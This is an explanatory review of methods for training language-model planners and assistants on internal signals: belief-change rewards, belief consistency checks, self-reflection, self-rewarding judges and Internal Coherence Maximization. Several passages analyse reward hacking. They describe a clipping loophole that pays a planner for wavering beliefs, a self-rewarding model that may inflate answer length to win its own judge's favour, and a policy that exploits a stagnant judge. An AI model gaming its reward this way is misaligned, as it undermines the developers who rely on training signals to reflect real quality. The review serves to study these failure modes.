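Training collapsed when λ was 0.5 or more. It was stable at 0.05 and worked best at 0.1. This is probably because the change in belief has no fixed upper limit, while the outcome reward does. The measured changes ranged from about −22 to 24. With λ at 0.1, the largest change is worth 2.4 points, already more than the 2 points for winning. With λ at 0.5, it is worth 12 points, so winning adds little to the total reward by comparison.

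By the definition used for the other methods, the reward is external, although the paper's title calls it intrinsic. The probabilities come from the model, but the program needs the true answer to look up the right one, and the outcome reward also depends on that answer. Someone therefore has to supply the answer for every training game, though the trained planner no longer needs it to play.

### When changing one's mind pays

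Replacing negative changes with zero creates a loophole. Suppose the model's belief in the true answer starts at 0.01 and goes up, down and up again.

| Turn | Belief | Change | Change after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| Total | – | 1.39 | 2.77 |

Without clipping, the changes always add up to the last log probability minus the first, so a detour adds no reward. Clipping the changes means that a planner that takes a detour is rewarded twice for the same progress.

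The paper's penalties only partly close this loophole. With λ at 0.1, the second rise adds 0.139 to the total reward and the two extra turns subtract 0.10, so the planner still gains 0.039 when its belief wavers. Any pair of turns in which belief falls and then recovers by a factor of more than about 2.7 increases the total reward. The penalty of 1 for repeating a question is large enough to prevent repeats, but it doesn't apply to a new question with the same effect.

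The turn penalty may be weaker still. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward for the same turn, so a penalty that every game receives on that turn cancels out. But Auzina and colleagues report that this penalty helped more than any other signal they added for stability, so their code may apply it in a way that isn't in the printed formula, for example by including finished games in the mean.

Each turn's advantage depends only on that turn's reward, so a question that lowers belief earns no credit for making a later rise possible. Training therefore does not directly encourage the planner to lower its belief on purpose and then raise it again. However, the method penalizes a misleading question no more than a useless one, and it gives full credit for regaining lost belief.

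Clipping also limits the penalty to the planner when a simulated user gives a poor answer to a reasonable question. In one example game, the secret word was "honeycrisp", a mostly red apple, but the user answered no to a question about red apples. Such an answer could lower belief in the true word. In the experiments, clipping gave the best and most stable training, while the unclipped reward produced large negative updates. The number of questions per game and the share of repeated questions also fell faster than under GRPO, so wavering evidently did not dominate.

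A simple alternative would reward belief only when it passes its previous maximum. In the example, the third turn would then earn nothing and the total would be 1.39. The paper compares several ways of scaling and clipping the reward but doesn't include this one.

### Checking beliefs against what happens next

ReBel, a method from May 2026, does without a true answer for each belief. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, have the planner write down what it believes about its surroundings, then check those beliefs against later observations. The planner chooses from a fixed list of statements, which for the van might include "the parcel is in the warehouse" and "the van is empty". Training works as follows:

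1. The planner writes its beliefs, a line of reasoning and an action.
2. The environment carries out the action and returns an observation, which may confirm or contradict some of the beliefs.
3. The consistency reward is the share of checkable statements that the planner got right. If the observation can check three statements and two are right, the reward is 2/3.
4. A belief that the planner can't check yet goes into a buffer. When evidence arrives, the reward goes to the step at which the planner wrote the belief.
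5. The algorithm adds the consistency reward to the environment's own reward and compares steps at which different rollouts had the same beliefs.

The last step addresses credit assignment. Two long rollouts rarely reach the same situation, so the algorithm often has no alternative to compare a single action with. The planner holds the same short list of beliefs in both rollouts more often. If it believes in both that the parcel is in the warehouse, but drives there in one and to the shop in the other, the algorithm can compare those two actions directly.

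Tang and colleagues used ReBel to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model completed 93.2% of the ALFWorld tasks and 75.1% of the WebShop tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% with GRPO. The comparison isn't quite equal, because only the ReBel model was first trained on examples with written beliefs.

A second experiment added the parts one at a time, starting each version from the same initial training:

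| Version | ALFWorld success (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.9 |
| With written beliefs | 78.1 |
| With steps also grouped by belief | 93.0 |
| With the consistency reward as well | 96.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from writing beliefs down and using them to compare steps. The consistency reward adds 3.9 points, about the same as the standard deviation across the three main runs (4.1 points). The experiment is therefore better evidence for finer credit assignment than for the belief reward.

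A planner could exploit this reward too, by repeatedly looking at things it already knows, because each step can earn some consistency reward. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the average ALFWorld attempt shortened from about 30 steps to 9 during training.

ReBel still uses the environment's reward for completing the task, and people have to define the statements and the rules for checking them. The paper describes the consistency signal as self-supervised because no one labels individual steps, but the evidence comes from the environment.

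### Learning from actions without a reward

Many environments provide observations but no reliable reward. A website, for example, may accept a form without showing whether every field was right. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train planners for such settings with ordinary supervised learning, which teaches a model to reproduce given text. At each point in an expert's demonstration, the planner proposes a few other actions, tries them and records what happens. If the expert loads the parcel at the warehouse and the planner instead tries driving to the shop, it records that the van is at the shop and the parcel is still at the warehouse.

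The researchers use these records in two ways. In implicit world modeling, the planner learns to predict the state that follows each action, then trains on the expert's actions. In self-reflection, the same model receives the results of both actions and explains why the expert's choice is better, for example because the van can't deliver a parcel it hasn't loaded. It then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action.

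The next table gives success rates in percent for Llama 3.1 8B in five of the eight environments. Imitation means training on the expert's actions alone.

| Environment | Before training | Imitation | World modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
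| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation in all 24 combinations of three models and eight environments. Self-reflection helped most in TravelPlanner, where a plan has to satisfy several constraints at once. The 8B model still failed more than 90% of the time on realistic websites.

In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the model explain the expert's actions without trying any alternatives or seeing their results. Training on those explanations lowered its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0% and its ALFWorld score from 80.5% to 74.2%. They suggest that the explanations contained invented facts. When the same model had observed outcomes to explain, training on its explanations improved its planning.

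Self-reflection still depends on the expert's choices, because the explanation always has to favour them. It worked best when the planner tried two to four alternatives at each point. When the planner tried many, some also led to success, and self-reflection became less effective. If the planner has to defend the expert's choice against an equally good one, it can only give a false reason, which then becomes training text.

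These methods need fewer demonstrations than imitation. On WebShop, they beat imitation on the full set of expert data while using only an eighth of it. In three environments where the researchers could reward success, later reinforcement learning with GRPO also reached better final results when it started from models trained with these methods than from models trained by imitation.

### Training a planner on its own explanations

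Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, also removed the expert. The planner attempts a task, writes an explanation of what went well or badly, and is then trained on that explanation. The record of the attempt is in the training prompt, but training raises the probability of only the explanation's tokens. Old explanations aren't in the prompt during the next attempt, so any improvement must come from the changed weights.

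The tasks were to fix bugs in real software. In one, a failed test left behind old records that made later tests fail. The model fixed the bug, and its explanation singled out the decision to clear the records as soon as an error occurred. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 problems and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It solved 44.2% before training and 49.2% after 20 updates. When trained using GRPO with a reward for passing tests, it solved 48.0% after 40 updates and 46.0% after 90.

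The difference between 49.2% and 48.0% is only six problems. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that weak tests or leaked training data account for a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench benchmarks. The speed advantage is stronger, since 40 updates took 4.3 hours with explanations and 8.3 hours with GRPO. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the base model scored 23.9% and GRPO 25.3%. The paper gives two figures for the explanation method, 26.8% in the abstract and 29.0% in the main text, so the size of its gain is unclear.

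The most relevant result for intrinsic training comes from a version in which the model never learned whether its solution had passed the final tests. This version also scored 49.2%. Light and colleagues suggest that the model could learn enough from what it saw while working, including tests it ran itself. But the final tests still influenced the training, because the researchers had used them to select problems that the base model solved in some of three attempts and failed in others.

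The method may also help with problems on which every attempt fails, where GRPO learns nothing. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on single problems that it had failed 64 times out of 64. After 40 updates, the success rates were 1.75% on one problem and 3.29% on another. The 64 failures don't show that the model started at zero, because a model that succeeded 1.75% of the time would fail 64 attempts in a row about a third of the time. On a third problem, the success rate rose from 2 in 64 attempts to about 12%, which is better evidence of learning.

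Comparing step probabilities before and after training may help explain why training on explanations changes actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labelled each step as correct or incorrect. After ten updates, 32% of the correct steps had become more likely, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. Under GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%. If the labels are reliable, explanations can direct credit to particular steps without a numerical reward.

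What the model writes also affects how it later acts. When the prompt asked how it could have solved a problem more directly, its later attempts took 13% fewer turns. A mistaken explanation could presumably change behaviour just as easily, and the method does not independently check the explanations' quality. According to the paper, training can reinforce such mistakes. Progress levelled off after about 20 updates, perhaps because the explanations became repetitive. The runs were too short to show whether performance would collapse late in training, as it has with majority votes.

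### What still comes from outside

All four methods use information that the planner couldn't produce alone.

| Method | From the environment | Answers or success signals | Examples and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔBelief-RL | Replies to questions | True answer and final outcome | Gemini's example questions |
| ReBel | Observations after each action | Reward for completing the task | Examples with beliefs; list of statements and checks |
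| Early Experience | States after the planner's own actions | None | Expert demonstrations |
| Self-retrospection without a verdict | Files, command output and the planner's own tests | Test results, used to select problems | Prompt for the explanations |

Of the four methods, self-retrospection comes closest to training an acting planner without labels, but it still needs an environment that exposes mistakes. None of the four trains a web, tool-using or household planner on internal signals alone. Auzina and colleagues hope that better-calibrated beliefs may one day allow training without outside verification.

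Removing the true answer from ΔBelief-RL creates one difficulty. The obvious substitute is the model's own best guess, much as voting replaces an answer key with the most common answer. Suppose the parcel is in warehouse A, but the planner assigns probabilities of 20% to A, 60% to B and 20% to C. A and B are in the north, and C is in the south. The planner can ask either whether the parcel is in the north or whether it is in B.

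| Question and answer | A afterwards | B afterwards | Reward using the true answer, A | Reward using the guess, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the north? Yes | 25% | 75% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| In B? No | 50% | 0% | 0.92 | 0 |

When the reward is based on the true answer, asking whether the parcel is in B is the better choice because the reply exposes the planner's mistake. When the reward is based on the planner's guess, that question earns nothing, while asking about the north earns a reward because it makes the planner more confident in the wrong warehouse. Switching to a new best guess after each reply wouldn't help, because the highest probability still falls from 60% to 50% when the planner learns that B is wrong. The guess-based reward therefore trains the planner to avoid asking about B, even though it needs that answer and the environment replies truthfully in both cases.

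## Training a model on its own judgement of quality and values

Many requests to a language model have no clearly right or wrong result, unlike a search for a parcel, which ends at the right warehouse or the wrong one. For example, a good reply to a customer complaining about a late parcel is helpful, honest and harmless, but there is no answer key or simulator to check it against, and no single correct answer to vote on. Rewarding such replies without human raters requires a model to judge them. The experiments in this section used chat replies and true-or-false labels, not plans made of actions.

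### Why a confident reply need not be a good one

Correct solutions to a mathematics problem share a final answer, but good replies to a complaint about a late delivery can all be different. Suppose a model writes the same stock apology 20% of the time and has a 2% chance of writing each of 40 other replies that explain the delay and give a new delivery time. The model writes a useful reply 80% of the time, but the apology is ten times as likely as any single useful reply. The apology's high probability reflects how typical it is rather than how much it helps the customer.

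*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses training in which the reward is a reply's log probability under the current model. In the simplest case, with exact updates and a β of 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results. The stock apology would go from 20% to 71% after one round and to 99.6% after two. Other confidence rewards produce the same sharpening. The model never assesses the reply, although the paper presents this reward as a model acting as a judge.

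Experiments also give little reason to trust a model's confidence as a reward on open-ended requests. When Gorbett and Shirazi rewarded two instruction-tuned models for low entropy on such requests, the trained versions won 50.5% and 51.7% of comparisons with the original models, about what chance would give.

### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model read its answers and grade them against a written rubric. They started with Llama 2 70B and 3,200 requests with answers written by people, from a collection called Open Assistant. Another 1,630 examples taught the model how to grade. An early version of the model wrote these gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. Each round of self-training then had five steps:

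1. Llama 2-Chat, a separate model, writes new requests similar to the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. It grades each answer three times out of five, and the average becomes the score. The rubric covers relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. The model trains on the pairs, and the new version starts the next round.

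The training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, it computes

x = β [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))]

Here π is the probability under the current model and π₀ the probability under a reference model. The loss is −log σ(x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If the two models are the same, x is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With a β of 0.1, as in this experiment, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's reduces the loss to 0.63. The formula doesn't include the difference between the scores, so it treats a pair scored 4.3 and 4.0 the same way as a pair scored 5 and 1.

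| Measure | Human examples only | After one round of self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The paper counts the training on human examples as its first iteration, so its three iterations include only two rounds of self-training. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgements. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and ranked the models in the same order.

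The model became a better judge of its own work, mostly because of grading examples that came from people. Before it was trained on these examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-training added another 3.0. The wording of the rubric had a larger effect than either. With a different five-point rubric, the model's initial agreement was only 26.6%.

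It is less clear how much the answers improved. Their average length more than doubled, and judges often give higher scores to longer answers. If the model rewarded length for its own sake and GPT-4 did too, the win rate would rise even if the answers were no better. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave reward hacking for later study. They also decided when to stop each round by having Claude 2, another outside model, compare saved versions, so the process did not rely on the model's judgement alone.

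### How bias can build up from round to round

Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tested four rounds in which the model, besides answering and grading, also compares its own gradings and trains on the better ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains the reason for training the model's grading as well. If the judge stops improving, its feedback becomes less useful and the policy starts to exploit it.

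The table shows how often the judge agreed with people, using the stricter of two ways to count ties. Both methods corrected for answer length.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Both judges performed best in the second round. The judge trained with meta-rewarding reached a higher peak but still declined afterwards. The rounds differ by only a few points, so this is modest evidence that the judge gets worse, but good evidence that it does not keep improving.

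In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) studied smaller models, with around 7 billion parameters, whose gains from self-rewarding sometimes faded after several rounds. They suspect that errors in the reward accumulate. If two answers are equally good, the model still has to choose a winner, and DPO trains it to prefer that answer more and more strongly. The new model, which carries this arbitrary preference, grades the next round of answers.

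CREAM tries to detect such pairs by having the previous round's model rank the same answers. The more the two rankings agree, the higher the consistency rate C. The training loss becomes

loss = C × (loss if w is better) + (1 − C) × (loss if l is better)

This loss is lowest when σ(x) equals C. With a C of 0.9, training pushes x up to about 2.2 and no further. With a C of 0.5, the best value of x is 0, so the model learns no preference. Ordinary DPO corresponds to a C of 1 and has no stopping point, because a larger x always lowers the loss.

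Wang and colleagues report better performance and more consistent rewards with CREAM. The consistency is weak evidence on its own, since the method trains for it. Like Cross-Model Entropy, CREAM can't correct a bias that both models share, such as a preference for longer answers. The researchers considered a rubric too difficult for small models, so the reward in these experiments was the change in an answer's log probability relative to a reference model. This favours answers that earlier training had already made more likely.

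A related concern is self-preference bias, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from another source. In the self-rewarding loop, the model writes all four answers it grades, so adding half a point to each wouldn't change the ranking. The bias would do damage if the model preferred its most typical answers, such as the stock apology, because that preference would decide which answer wins.

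None of the self-rewarding experiments above isolates this effect. A direct test would compare the model's grades with human grades for answers of equal length and quality, and repeat the comparison after each round. Without that test, we can't rule out that the fading gains come from a preference for length or from ordinary grading errors.

Training can also amplify existing behaviour without any grading. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) report in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that majority-vote training strengthens whichever safety behaviour, refusal or compliance, already dominates. Their evidence is much stronger for refusal.

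### Labels that predict one another

Instead of grading each answer separately, a model can look for a set of judgements that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, call their method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It labels a collection of claims as true or false. A claim may be that a solution is correct or that one reply is more helpful than another. ICM then gives the whole set of labels a score:

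U = αP − I

To calculate P, ICM shows the pretrained model all the labels except one and has it predict the missing one. ICM repeats this for every label and adds up the log probabilities. The term I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled "true". The weight α was usually 50.

One example in the paper has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. In each pair, one claim must be labelled true and the other false. If the model is shown that honesty is more harmless than lying, it can predict that correct code is more harmless than cheating. Labelling honesty and cheating as the more harmless options is also logically consistent, but those labels are harder to predict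 from one another.

There are too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to about eight claims.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and asks the model for the likeliest label given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent ways to label the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
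4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls, it accepts the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a number that shrinks during the search.

The last rule helps the search escape a bad start. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at step 1,000.

Without the check for contradictions, the search on helpfulness nearly always ended with the same label on every claim, which is easy to predict but useless. Subtracting I was not enough to prevent contradictions, because with α at 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by at most 2 points, the same amount as a 4% drop in the probability of one label.

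### The comparison with human labels

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on ICM's labels and, for comparison, on labels from other sources. The table shows accuracy on new examples, in percent.

| Task | Human or benchmark labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a solution to a math problem correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is an answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
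| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on the three tasks with factual answers. On the question about replies, it beat human labels by 2.5 points. The training labels there came from one person per example, while a majority of four people decided the test answers. The result therefore shows that ICM can be more reliable than a single annotator, but not that its judgement is better than people's, since people's judgement was the standard. The blog task comes closer to testing that, because the answers came from the bloggers' own information and five human annotators scored only about 60%.

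Wen and colleagues then trained a chat assistant. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies using a faster version of ICM, which trains on some of the labels and uses the resulting model to relabel the rest. They trained the same pretrained model on these labels, instead of human ratings, to make a reward model. The reward model then scored the assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

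A second assistant learned from a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The evaluator was a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so any preference that Claude models share would have counted as quality.

The reward models themselves differed more in accuracy. ICM's reward model was 79% accurate on a standard test, 6% better than one trained on 512 human labels but worse than one trained on 5,000. The largest gaps were on difficult chat comparisons and on mathematics, where the model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% and most of the others were close to chance.

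### How the results held up in 2026

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) examines which parts of ICM matter. Fabien Roger is an author of both this paper and the ICM paper. Much simpler methods did nearly as well as ICM on some tasks. In one such method, the model labelled each claim separately, a program removed the contradictions, and the model trained on the result. This almost matched training on correct labels for mathematics and on human labels for helpfulness, but not for common misconceptions.

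On helpfulness, showing the model a single example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it examples with the benchmark's labels. A random label can't have taught the model which replies are helpful, so the example presumably made the task clear. Part of ICM's advantage over an untrained model may also come from making the task clear, similar to the gains in mathematics from learning the answer format.

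They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on helpfulness, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were the same, and other groups reported similar problems. As with confidence rewards, only someone who had the correct answers could tell when accuracy had peaked.

Human labels also had an advantage with larger training sets. When the researchers used about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000 to 3,000, accuracy with the benchmark's labels rose by about 10 points. Most of the unsupervised methods did not improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within two passes through the data. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* says this is likely because large training runs teach a model something new, whereas unsupervised methods only bring out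 what it already knows. The researchers did not test ICM on the larger training sets.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods on less convenient data. ICM was too expensive to include, so they used a cheaper substitute that repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. They also tested several methods that look for a "truth" direction in the model's internal activity. Three results are particularly relevant to judging quality:

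- In some mathematics prompts, a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points.
- When the task was to label political statements as accurate or inaccurate, nearly all methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.
- When mathematics solutions and political opinions appeared together, the methods gave opinions scores nearly as extreme as those for solutions, although an opinion such as support for a tax has no agreed truth value.

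These failures follow from how the methods work. Labels based on political leaning can be consistent and easy to predict from one another, so a method that searches for coherent labels won't necessarily favour factual ones. Similarly, a model judging delivery plans might favour those that mention a manager's approval. Its labels would be consistent, and the reward would teach the planner to mention approval more often. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed because people most want these methods for tasks where they can't check the answers.

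### Eliciting values and instilling them

Eliciting a value brings out a standard that the model has already learned from its training text, while instilling one gives the model a standard that it lacks or wouldn't apply by itself. Wen and colleagues designed a task to show the limit of elicitation. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and built pairs of poems in which the one containing the word "sun" always counted as better. The model had to pick the better poem without being told about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

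*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for this result. It defines coherent labels as those with a short description under the pretrained model, meaning that the model needs little extra information to reproduce them. Optimizing for coherence therefore works well when the model's predictions are already close to the desired standard. The paper describes the overall procedure as semi-supervised, since a few human labels fix the goal and coherence guides the model on new cases.

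Suppose the model gives the sun rule a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, and expects each human preference to be equally likely to go either way if the rule is false. Each human label that fits the rule then doubles the odds that it is true. The rule's probability rises to about 51% after ten such labels and 97% after fifteen. Reading unlabelled poems doesn't change the odds.

Moral judgements are an intermediate case, because the training text contains many of them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels agreed with the recorded human judgements at least 81% of the time, more often than the answers from the chat versions of the same models did.

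Gains on a second benchmark varied by type of question. On commonsense morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. On utilitarian questions, which asked which of two events was more pleasant, it rose only from 52% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another possibility is that people write moral judgements far more often than they compare how pleasant two events are, which would leave the model with less knowledge of pleasantness to elicit.

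They also tested whether models affirm the same human rights for 213 groups of people. Pretrained models failed on 12.0% of the statements, chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. Coherence probably helped directly here, because the label for one group is a good guide to the label for the next. But if the model's usual answer about a right were wrong, coherence would spread that mistake across groups.

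To train an assistant, Alizadeh and colleagues first trained a reward model on 4,000 ICM labels, then used it to label the rest of a set of about 199,000 examples. The final reward model agreed with human judgements 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, a rate close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. The assistant trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart, but the paper doesn't name the judge, so the win rate is hard to interpret.

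Both benchmarks measure agreement with particular people. The first is presented as a record of participants' opinions, not a standard to follow, and the second used English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain. High accuracy therefore shows that a model can reproduce common opinions from such groups, but not that the opinions are right or that other societies share them. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods may fail where a widespread and consistent human belief is wrong.

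Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM with a constitution, a list of principles written by people. The model would judge which reply follows each principle better, and people would check that it had understood the principles as intended. The delivery planner may have learned enough in pretraining to judge that it shouldn't lie about a late parcel. But if a shop wants drivers to wait until its owner returns from lunch, someone has to tell the planner.
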